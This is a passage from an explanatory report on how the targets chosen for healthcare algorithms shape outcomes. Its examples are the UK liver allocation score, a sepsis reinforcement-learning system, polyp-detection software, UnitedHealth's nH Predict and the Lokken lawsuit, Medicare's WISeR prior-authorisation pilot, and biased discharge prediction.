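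Several sources suggest that the score disadvantages younger patients. PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient groups, quotes a 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. According to that study, the score predicts more benefit for older patients, even some below the usual threshold for joining the list, than for many younger patients with severe disease. *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* repeats the hepatologist Palak Trivedi's claim to the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

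The agency's figures show a large difference by age, though they do not support a claim that strong. For the results that accompany the 2021 methods paper, NHS Blood and Transplant used 1,194 registrations from 2018–19 to simulate who would have received the available livers under several versions of the score. The table compares what happened that year with the simulated results for the version the agency's working group recommended.

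| Age | Registrations | Received a liver | Would have received one | Died or became too ill | Would have done so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17–49 | 376 | 156 (41%) | 131 (35%) | 12 | 10 |
| 60 and over | 394 | 213 (54%) | 252 (64%) | 28 | 21 |

Younger patients received fewer livers in the simulation, but no more of them died or became too ill for surgery. Older patients received more, and fewer of them died. The result is therefore easy to defend on the outcome the scheme was meant to improve. But the younger patients lost time, because more of them would have gone on waiting.

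A different problem with the original score was that patients with liver cancer received few offers. They made up 21% of the registrations but received 12% of the livers, and in a simulation, the score then in use ranked them first for only 5% of donors. The agency's monitoring committee had already raised concerns about this when *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) raised the issue in *The Lancet* and called for transparency.

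The problem arose partly because the agency had little data on how long patients survive without a transplant. Few people remain on the list for more than two years, because most have by then received a transplant, died or left it. The working group replaced the unreliable survival curves with ones based on published studies. Under its recommended version, cancer patients would receive 15% of the livers. It acknowledged that this would also give more livers to older patients, since cancer patients tend to be older.

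The choice of version shows that the people responsible did not treat life-years as the only goal. Of the 14 versions they simulated, they rejected the four with the most estimated patient-years because those gave cancer patients too little priority. The recommended version produced 3,886 patient-years, against 4,086 for the score then in use, with almost the same number of deaths (48 and 49). They gave up about 5% of the estimated life-years for a fairer distribution and more plausible predictions. They weighed these goals against each other when choosing between versions of the score, not within the formula itself.

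### What the liver scheme's defenders and critics want

The scheme's stated aims were to minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joins it. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how they compared ranking patients by need, by survival after transplant and by the difference between the two. The designers chose the difference because it reflects both urgency and how much a particular liver would help. Before 2018, transplant centres received livers by region and mostly chose the patient in greatest need, so equally ill people could have different chances of a transplant depending on where they lived.

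The effect on deaths has been less clear than the simulations suggested. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the change, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The pandemic disrupted part of this period, and the number of donors also affects these outcomes, so a before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the score.

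PSC Support and the other groups accept that the scheme has reduced deaths on the list. They ask for it to count quality of life as well, and to give more weight to years gained beyond five, now that more data exist. The survival data count patients' years on the list in full, however poor their quality of life. One patient, who received a liver at 39 after waiting more than three years, could do little but nap on the sofa by the second year. Another had planned to end their life if things got any worse.

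The omission is odd because impaired quality of life is a reason for a transplant under NHS Blood and Transplant's selection policy. The allocation scheme partly accounts for this by reserving about 10% of the livers that reach the main adult list for patients with "variant syndromes", conditions such as intractable itching that the usual measures of severity miss. These patients are ranked by waiting time. One patient quoted by the charities got a liver this way after two years of itching so severe that sleep was almost impossible.

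The agency updated the score's estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the model for patients without cancer. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked patients by the score. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, reported that a committee had finished a wider review of the scheme and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the next stage, implementation. Rowe had served on the 2021 working group and co-wrote the critique in *The Lancet*.

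### Choosing sepsis treatment for survival alone

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented the AI Clinician in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*. Rather than only producing a ranking, it recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. Patients with sepsis often need these to keep up their blood pressure, and doctors disagree about how much of each to give. The researchers trained the system with reinforcement learning on the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions in Boston, then tested it on about 79,000 from other American hospitals.

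The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted patients' conditions into 750 states. At each step, the system could choose one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for 25 possible combinations. It received a reward of 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty of 100 if not, with no other rewards or penalties. The system used the records to estimate which combination in each state would lead to the highest expected reward, assuming it also chose well at every later step.

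With a reward this simple, developers don't have to decide how many dose reductions equal a death, as they did for OVISS. But the reward treats a patient who goes home and recovers the same as one who never again walks or recognises a relative. That difference matters in sepsis. *Long-term Cognitive Impairment and Functional Disability Among Survivors of Severe Sepsis* (Iwashyna, Ely and colleagues, 2010) found that the share of patients with moderate to severe cognitive impairment rose from 6.1% before the illness to 16.7% afterwards. The reward also ignores complications of treatment unless they lead to death within 90 days.

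On average, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched its recommendations. That is weak evidence for following it, because these patients may have been easier to treat in ways the records did not capture.

*Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), by Gottesman, Johansson, Komorowski and colleagues, describes a further difficulty with testing any such system on old records. Standard methods rely on patients whose doctors made the same decisions the software would have made, and such patients become rare when treatment involves many decisions. If doctors and software agreed 60% of the time, independently at each of 18 steps, only about one patient in 10,000 would have had the recommended treatment throughout. A huge dataset can therefore contain very little evidence about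 the software's policy as a whole.

The original team later changed the reward to meet safety constraints. In *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues defined four kinds of hazardous decision in treating sepsis. The original system made fewer decisions of three kinds than doctors did, and the difference in the fourth was not statistically significant. After retraining with the new reward, the system was safer by these measures and performed no worse. The new reward included clinical knowledge that the survival reward had left out, but not disability or patients' wishes. The comparison used past records, so it cannot show what would happen to patients treated on the system's advice.

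Randomised evidence gives little support to the system's general preference for less fluid. The CLOVERS trial, *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (2023), assigned 1,563 patients either to less fluid with earlier vasopressors or to more fluid. Deaths before discharge home by day 90 were similar, at 14.0% and 14.9% respectively. The trial did not test the AI Clinician directly, because the system tailors its doses to each patient. It does show that simply giving more patients less fluid and earlier vasopressors does not greatly improve survival. When survival hardly differs between treatments, the outcomes missing from the reward should count for more in choosing between them.

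### More polyps found, few cancers prevented

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes polyps, growths in the bowel that may turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate. This is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, the most common type of polyp that can become cancerous.

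The software increases this rate. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Colonoscopy for Polyp Detection* (Soleymanjahi, Huebner and colleagues, 2024) pooled 44 randomised trials with 36,201 participants. Doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. The gain was smaller for advanced growths, the ones most likely to become cancer, which doctors found in 12.7% of patients with the software and 11.5% without it. Doctors using the software also removed almost two more harmless polyps for every ten colonoscopies.

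Removing an adenoma may prevent a cancer, but most small adenomas would never become cancerous. A patient with several tiny polyps may also have to come back years earlier for another colonoscopy, because doctors decide when to repeat it partly by the number and size of the polyps they found last time. Another colonoscopy means another day of bowel preparation and a small risk of bleeding or a perforated bowel.

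In 2025, a panel convened by the *BMJ* compared these outcomes. In *Computer Aided Detection and Diagnosis of Polyps in Adult Patients Undergoing Colonoscopy*, Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues estimated that using the software in colonoscopies for 10,000 people would, over ten years, prevent 11 cases of bowel cancer and two deaths from it, and lead to about 635 more people having surveillance colonoscopies. The panel made a weak recommendation against routine use.

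By these figures, about 58 people have additional surveillance for each cancer prevented. Leaving aside the other harms and benefits, the software is worthwhile for someone who thinks avoiding a cancer is more than 58 times as important as avoiding the surveillance. Many people would fall on each side of that threshold, which is a good reason for a weak recommendation. The cancer figures come from a simulation because the trials did not follow patients long enough to count cancers, so the true benefit could be larger or smaller.

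The American Gastroenterological Association's own guideline from the same year, *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*, made no recommendation either way. The two panels reviewed much the same trials and agreed that the software finds more polyps, but this did not settle whether hospitals should use it.

### McDougall's argument about patients' values

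Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist, argued in *Computer Knows Best?* (2019) that an AI system that ranks treatments may take over a judgement that belongs to the patient. Her main example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which gave cancer doctors a ranked list of treatment options. The argument has four premises:

1. Which treatment is best for a patient depends on the patient's values as well as on medical facts. One person may want to live as long as possible and another to suffer as little as possible.
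2. A system cannot rank treatments without some standard for what counts as better, such as length of life.
3. The system's designers or its training set this standard in advance, so it does not reflect the values of the patient in the room.
4. Doctors and patients may accept the ranking as an expert's answer without noticing that it depends on a choice of values.

McDougall concludes that such systems threaten shared decision-making and could bring back a form of paternalism, with "computer knows best" replacing "doctor knows best". She proposes making the systems "value-flexible" rather than giving them up. The software would rank the options according to the patient's priorities, and might even prompt a conversation about values that would otherwise not take place.

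Ezio Di Nucci replied in *Should We Be Afraid of Medical AI?* (2019) that McDougall had confused AI in general with machine learning, overlooked how machine learning could make treatment more personal, and failed to distinguish advice from decisions. The last objection is the most serious, because it bears on the fourth premise. If Watson's output is only advice, the doctor and patient can still choose the second option on the list. McDougall answered in the same journal that she saw both risks and opportunities in these systems and was not predicting disaster.

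Di Nucci's point about personalisation does not rebut the first three premises. More data can improve a prediction of how long Margaret would live after her operation, but it cannot show how much she minds losing her independence. A system could try to infer this from the choices of similar patients, but it would then be weighing her outcomes by other people's priorities.

The distinction between advice and decisions is sound, but it protects patients only if somebody uses the freedom to disagree with the advice. Experiments can test whether clinicians do correct such systems. How the advice is presented also matters. Debrabander and Mertes (2022), in *Watson, Autonomy and Value Flexibility*, accept that the way Watson presents its results might affect patients' ability to decide for themselves, though not necessarily in the way McDougall described. A list with one option at the top can lead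 to a different conversation from a table showing how each option would affect survival, pain and independence.

### Should the system do one thing well?

Another response is to keep the system narrow, so that it predicts survival or finds polyps as accurately as it can, and to leave the clinician to weigh the result alongside everything else. A single prediction is easier to check than a weighted sum. Patients also change their minds as an illness progresses, and it is easier to account for that in a conversation than in a formula.

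In *Clinical Decisions Using AI Must Consider Patient Values* (2022), Birch, Creel and colleagues object to diagnostic systems with a built-in threshold, because patients differ in how they weigh a missed disease against a false alarm. A system that reported the probability of disease instead would let the clinician find out what the patient wants.

The division of labour works best when the system only reports a prediction. The AI Clinician recommends a dose, which already assumes that only survival matters. The polyp detector just reports what it finds, but its output still leads to extra surveillance unless doctors also change how they respond to small polyps. Even a prediction alone can skew a decision. If Margaret's doctor can tell her that the operation raises her chance of being alive in two years from 60% to 80%, but can say only that recovery "may be hard", the precise number will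 probably get more attention than it deserves. Predicting function and treatment burden as well would help, and Margaret would still decide how much each outcome matters.

Leaving the weights to individual clinicians would not work in liver allocation, because the patients competing for an organ are in different hospitals and each has a doctor who wants the best for them. Somebody has to set common weights in advance. Leaving quality of life out of the score gives it a weight of zero. PSC Support acknowledges that quality of life is difficult to measure fairly across different liver diseases, but wants those running the scheme to try. The bulletin in which Manas announced the end of the review also mentions plans for a questionnaire in which recipients of any solid organ would report their own outcomes.

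## Cost and length of stay as targets in insurance coverage decisions

When a doctor recommends treatment, an insurer may still have to approve payment. Software can help by predicting how long a patient will need care or checking a request against the coverage rules. Both are useful, but patients can lose out if the insurer, or a company working for it, treats fewer days of care or fewer payments as the goal.

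### Care after hospital in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals and doctors directly, based on the volume of care they provide. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, accepts that this may encourage unnecessary care. Members can instead join a Medicare Advantage plan, run by a private insurer that receives a largely fixed amount for each member. The insurer has the opposite incentive, because it keeps more money when members use less care. It also has some reason to be careful, since it pays if a member goes home too early and has to return to hospital.

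Post-acute care is expensive. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or therapy, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. The average was $24,000 for a rehabilitation facility, which provides more intensive therapy, and $43,000 for a long-term care hospital, which treats people with complicated conditions for weeks. KFF, a health policy research organisation, also reports that 95% of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require prior authorisation for a skilled nursing facility. Under these plans, the insurer must agree to pay before the patient moves in, and it can review the stay later to decide whether to keep paying.

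### What nH Predict does

naviHealth manages post-acute care for several Medicare Advantage insurers. It started working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought it in May 2020. Its software, nH Predict, compares a new patient with a database of about six million others, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in an advocacy newsletter.

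According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how much function a patient may regain in a nursing facility, how intensive the therapy will be and how long the stay will last. It also estimates the risk of a return to hospital and the help the patient will need after discharge, and shows where similar patients went next.

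About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, handle the cases. They can approve coverage but cannot deny it. During a stay, a coordinator may use the estimates to plan the patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care or safety equipment. The coordinator also uses them to help set the date of the next coverage review. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorises more days or refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are doctors.

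The medical director has to apply Medicare's coverage rules. Among other things, the patient must need skilled nursing or therapy every day, and a nursing facility must be the only practical place to get it. The rules do not include how long similar patients stayed.

### The Lokken case

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023, his estate brought a proposed class action before a Minnesota federal court, under the name *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar suit.

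In *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that nH Predict's estimates dictated coverage in practice, that UnitedHealth disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from them, and that nobody properly considered patients' individual circumstances. In the stays they list, coverage ended within about 19 days, and one patient received no coverage. The similarity between these stays is weak evidence about the tool, because the plaintiffs are people whose coverage ended early, and regular scheduled reviews could produce much the same pattern without any algorithm.

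UnitedHealth, relying on sworn declarations, says that only doctors deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually and do not rely on nH Predict. It says coordinators set review dates using their own clinical judgement, with the tool as an aid. According to the declarations, coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023, and naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals.

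The strongest public evidence that the estimates became a target comes from naviHealth's internal documents. The news outlet STAT reported that the company set a 2023 goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that staff who missed the goal risked discipline. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly all of the allegations, including that the company punished employees for departing from the tool.

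In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims concern the company's contract with its members, under which "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs must show that UnitedHealth broke this promise by letting software decide, and the court will not rule on whether Lokken needed more care.

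In March 2026, the National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* reported that the court had ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its developers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The court refused a request for documents about employees' incentives to use the tool, which might have shown how managers enforced the 1% goal. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027. When UnitedHealth filed its latest answer in September 2026, the court had not certified a class or ruled on the merits.

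### How an estimate could shorten care

A 1% goal leaves very little room for differences between patients. For a projected stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. The goal may instead have applied to the average across many patients, which would allow some long stays. But if a coordinator has 50 patients with projected stays of 16 days each, or 800 days in total, the goal allows only eight extra days. If one patient needs two more weeks, the other patients' stays must total at least six days less than projected, whether or not those patients are ready to leave.

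The estimate could affect care even if UnitedHealth's account is entirely correct. Suppose doctors never see the estimate, and each review of a patient who still qualifies has an independent 5% chance of wrongly ending coverage. A patient reviewed twice while still qualifying would have about a 10% chance of wrongly losing coverage, and one reviewed five times would have about a 23% chance. A tool that leads to earlier or more frequent reviews could therefore increase wrongful denials without influencing any doctor's judgement. UnitedHealth says that coordinators remain responsible for the schedule, but the public evidence does not show how often they depart from the tool's suggestions or whether the tool leads them to hold more reviews.

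Past lengths of stay are also an unreliable guide to need. A stay may have ended because the patient recovered or because the insurer stopped paying. In an invented example, half of a group of similar patients need 14 days in a facility and the other half need 26, so the average need is 20. If insurers had stopped paying after 20 days and the patients had then left, the records would show stays of 14 and 20 days, an average of 17. If an insurer then set the limit at 17 days, the average in the new records would be 15.5. Retraining the model on those records would lower its estimate again.

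In Norman and Tahir's *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Michelle Mello, who co-wrote a Stanford study of insurers' use of AI, says that AI trained on the decisions of a bad human system could reproduce that system or make it worse, although her team also found real benefits. A model trained on a facility's records could also overestimate how long patients need to stay, because a facility that earns more from longer stays has a reason to keep patients after they are ready to leave. Comparing a long stay with similar cases is a reasonable way to notice that it may be unnecessary, provided that somebody then examines the patient's condition.

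### Denials and appeals

In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on Medicare Advantage insurers' denials of post-acute care. According to the plaintiffs' motion, which cites the report, UnitedHealth's denial rate for this care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth in 2019, which fits the plaintiffs' case. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and nursing homes during the same years, so the overall rate is not enough to determine how much each contributed to the rise.

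Two June 2026 reports by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General (OIG), a federal watchdog, cover more insurers. *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* deals with long-term care hospitals and rehabilitation facilities, and *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* deals with skilled nursing facilities. Both examine admission requests that 19 insurers received in June 2024. Together, these insurers cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026).

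| Where the patient would go | Requests denied | Appealed denials that insurers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% |
| Rehabilitation facility | 54% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 95% |

HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that the three largest insurers each denied more than 70% of requests for long-term care hospitals, and that UnitedHealth denied 66% of requests for rehabilitation. For-profit plans denied more requests than non-profit ones, which the investigators thought might reflect financial incentives. Patients usually wait in hospital during an appeal, often for five or six days, which exposes them to some risk of infections and falls even if the appeal succeeds.

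The 95% figure covers only the nursing facility denials that were appealed. Insurers denied about 120 of every 1,000 requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of those denials, or about 22, and the insurers reversed about 21. Nobody appealed the other 98, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 17% to 99%, if every reversal counts as a mistake. Some reversals may not reflect mistakes, because an appeal can include new documents. People are also more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the unappealed denials may have been wrong less often.

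The lawsuit's widely repeated "90% error rate" has the same weakness. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the figure is the share of challenged denials that the insurer reversed, and the complaint says that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

naviHealth stands out in both reports. It processed half of all nursing facility requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that did their own reviews and 9% for other contractors, as EIN Presswire's *HHS OIG reports highlight MA insurer denials for long-term care, rehab services* reports. Insurers overturned 97% of its appealed denials. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that it also had higher denial rates for the other two kinds of facility.

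The Spokesman-Review's *UnitedHealth's $3 billion AI push has bots calling doctors* (2026) describes the Inspector General's finding as being about companies that use naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict. But the data cover admissions in June 2024, and by UnitedHealth's sworn account, coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admissions a year earlier. The data do not cover decisions to end a stay already under way, for which UnitedHealth says coordinators still use the tool. UnitedHealth also says naviHealth never used it for rehabilitation or long-term care hospitals. If so, the high denial rates there must have another cause, such as naviHealth's rules, training or goals, and withdrawing the algorithm would not fix them.

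The Inspector General could not tell from the data how many denials were improper, and plans to examine a sample of case files. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the Inspector General's recommendation that it collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled each one.

### Paying vendors for averted spending

Traditional Medicare rarely requires prior authorisation, but in January 2026 CMS began testing it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The six-year pilot is called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. A private company in each state uses AI and human reviewers to check requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud. These include skin substitutes for wounds, implanted nerve stimulators, epidural steroid injections and keyhole surgery for knee osteoarthritis. The pilot excludes emergency care.

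Some of these services look like good candidates for review. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* reports KFF's finding that Medicare's average payment for a skin substitute rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024. Skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of the $12.3 billion that traditional Medicare spent on WISeR services in 2024. However, KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* predicts only a modest effect in the first year. Prior authorisation can reduce the number of unnecessary procedures but does not directly lower their price, which explains most of the growth in spending.

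The vendors earn money when they refuse a request, which CMS calls a non-affirmation. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets out the calculation. In symbols, the payment for a qualifying refusal is

$$\text{payment} = B \times (1-d) \times 0.25 \times q$$

The regional benchmark $B$ is the average amount that Medicare recently paid in the area when a patient had this service. CMS treats it as the spending that the refusal avoided. The vendor should get no credit for savings that Medicare was already making, so the discount $d$ is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's ordinary contractors in the state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The payment rate is 25%. The quality multiplier $q$ is 1 if the vendor earns at least 85% of the available quality points, 0.95 if it earns 60% to 84%, and 0.90 if it earns less.

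Suppose the benchmark for an injection is $2,000 and the discount is 10%. These two figures are invented, but the others come from the guide. For a refusal that stands, a vendor earns $2,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 1 = $450 with a high quality score and $405 with the lowest score. It earns nothing for an approval, however quickly and accurately it reviewed the request.

The formula counts spending on the refused service but not on any treatment the patient receives instead. If the patient in the example receives $1,500 worth of other treatment, Medicare saves only $500 and still pays the vendor $450. CMS acknowledges that nobody can know what a provider would have billed without the pilot. The formula also has no term for changes in the patient's pain or mobility.

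### Can a vendor profit from a wrong refusal?

Critics argue that a company paid for refusals will refuse too many requests. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards against this. A licensed clinician must review every refusal and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss a resubmission with a clinician. The company receives at most one payment per patient for a given service, bears the cost of every review, and loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or end a company's contract for poor performance.

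These rules remove the profit from a wrong refusal only when somebody successfully contests it, so the refusal remains profitable if the doctor or patient gives up. Suppose that the vendor in the example wrongly refuses a valid request, that doctors resubmit and win in 60% of such cases, and that each extra review costs the vendor $50. The vendor gains an average of 0.4 × $450 − 0.6 × $50 = $150 from each wrong refusal, compared with nothing from an approval. With these figures, wrong refusals remain profitable until doctors contest and win 90% of them.

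A formal appeal after a refusal takes more effort than a resubmission, because the provider must first carry out the procedure, submit a claim and have Medicare deny it. Few clinics are likely to do this for an expensive implant without knowing they will be paid.

The quality multiplier is a fairly weak deterrent. A vendor that makes 1,000 paid refusals at $450 each receives $450,000. If its quality score falls from the top band to the bottom one, it loses $45,000, which it can recover with about 111 more refusals. The threat of losing the contract therefore matters more, provided CMS's audits detect wrong refusals.

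Clinicians who review the software's recommendations provide a real check only if they disagree with it when it is wrong. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that busy reviewers will, because people often defer to automated recommendations.

None of this shows that vendors refuse valid requests in order to make money. The incentive could be much weaker if CMS paid a fixed fee per review, or paid equally for accurate approvals and accurate refusals. Medicare reimburses its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, whatever they decide, according to *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026). A fixed fee would, however, give vendors less reason to look hard for waste. CMS plans to exempt some doctors from review if vendors approve at least 90% of their requests, which would spare those doctors paperwork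 and leave vendors fewer requests to refuse.

### The pilot's first year

CMS expects a decision within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. Several vendors missed these deadlines early on. Hanson describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained the letters by suing the agency. In New Jersey, Genzeon had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters by late February. CMS asked Virtix Health, in Washington, about incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". It threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer, in Ohio, whose online portal was still not working weeks after it was due.

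Genzeon and Zyter mostly blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed the main problems. The letters do not show that anyone went without necessary care. The Washington State Hospital Association's April survey of 16 hospitals suggests that patients are waiting longer. Hospitals reported that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to complete in about two. The survey was small, and hospitals have an interest in opposing prior authorisation.

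The pilot has reduced use of the services it covers. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used more than 310 million patient records to compare the six pilot states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that between January and June, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the other states, and the other covered services fell by 19.5%. Use of services that did not need approval did not change significantly, so a general fall in demand is an unlikely explanation. But Neprash says the researchers cannot yet tell whether the care patients did not receive was wasteful or necessary.

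Vendors' earnings also don't match the fall in use, because CMS pays them only when they have refused a request. If a doctor stops requesting useless injections, Medicare saves money but the vendor earns nothing, whereas the vendor is paid if a doctor gives up on a useful procedure after one refusal.

Congress has come close to stopping the pilot. In June 2026, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a ban on federal funding for it, which Olsen presents as a sign of lawmakers' concern about delayed care (*House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). Democrats also pressed CMS to release more data (Olsen, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*, 2026). In July, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a repeal (Olsen, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization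 pilot*, 2026).

The House spending bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary funding law that left WISeR running. Hanson, writing in November 2026, notes that this law expires on December 11 and that Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has concluded that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress for review before it took effect.

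### Rules that require an individual decision

A 2023 CMS rule limits how Medicare Advantage insurers can use tools like nH Predict. Insurers must consider the patient's own medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes when they decide whether care is medically necessary. In February 2024 guidance, CMS said an insurer may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay in post-acute care, but may not end coverage based on that prediction alone. The insurer must first reassess the patient's condition.

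The rule therefore applies to the decision made at a review, but probably not to a tool that only helps to schedule the review. An insurer could comply while using the estimate to decide when and how often to check whether a patient still qualifies. The words "prediction alone" are also open to dispute. If a doctor reads the notes and then ends coverage on the projected day, an outsider would struggle to tell how much the projection influenced the decision.

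California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, applies to AI that health insurers use to review or manage care on grounds of medical necessity. Such a tool must base its determinations on the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances, not solely on group data. Only a doctor or another qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. Choosing review dates is arguably part of managing care, but an insurer could reply that setting a date is not a determination. The law may not help Medicare Advantage members, because federal law overrides most state regulation of their plans, as it did most of the claims in the Lokken case.

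The 2023 rule does not govern WISeR, which covers traditional Medicare. The pilot has a separate requirement for a clinician's review, and vendors must decide whether a service is appropriate for the particular patient. But the guide also tells them to apply the documentation requirements uniformly, for fairness. Uniform requirements make arbitrary refusals easier to spot, but they can also disadvantage a patient who has a good reason for treatment that the standard paperwork does not capture, unless the doctor has time to resubmit the request and explain the reason.

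## Saving time and beds inside hospitals and clinics

Hospitals, like insurers, want shorter stays. A patient who is well enough to go home but has no transport occupies a bed that someone in the emergency department may need, and an unused appointment wastes a doctor's time while other people wait weeks for one. Software that reduces this waste can benefit patients as well as managers. But it can also save time overall by making some patients wait longer or go without help, and a total in minutes or bed-days doesn't show which patients are affected.

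Hospitals' use of predictive AI for scheduling rose from 51% in 2023 to 67% in 2024, according to an American Hospital Association survey cited in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine* (Park and Newbold, 2026).

### Case managers for patients who were leaving anyway

Data analysts at the University of Chicago Medicine wanted to help patients go home as soon as they were ready. They planned to predict which patients were likely to leave early and give them case managers to deal with anything that might delay their discharge. Marshall Chin, a doctor and professor of healthcare ethics there, describes the project in UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*.

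The first version of the model used clinical data. Adding the patient's zip code made it more accurate at identifying short stays. But patients from poor or predominantly African-American neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the model would have directed case managers towards white, affluent and better-educated patients and away from those most likely to need help arranging their discharge.

The analysts noticed this themselves and, in Chin's words, were "horrified by the implications". They took the problem to the hospital's director of diversity, equity and inclusion and its equity committee, and later advocated formal fairness checks for new algorithms. Chin gives no figures for how many case managers the model would have redirected.

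In *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018), Chin and several Google researchers present the same case as a hypothetical. One remedy they discuss is equal allocation, which sets different thresholds for different groups so that each gets a proportionate share of the case managers, adjusted if necessary for differences in illness. They warn that equal shares of a resource do not guarantee equal outcomes.

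Equal allocation also doesn't fix a more basic fault, which is that the rule ignores how much time a case manager could save. Suppose Nina will probably stay three days, and a case manager could shorten this by half a day. Walter will probably stay nine days, the last three waiting for home care, and a case manager who starts early could save two. The Chicago rule chooses Nina, so it frees half a bed-day instead of two. Removing the zip code would not change this, because Walter's illness and living situation may predict a long stay just as well. Equal allocation would give Walter's neighbourhood its share of case managers, but within that neighbourhood the rule would still favour the patients expected to go home soonest.

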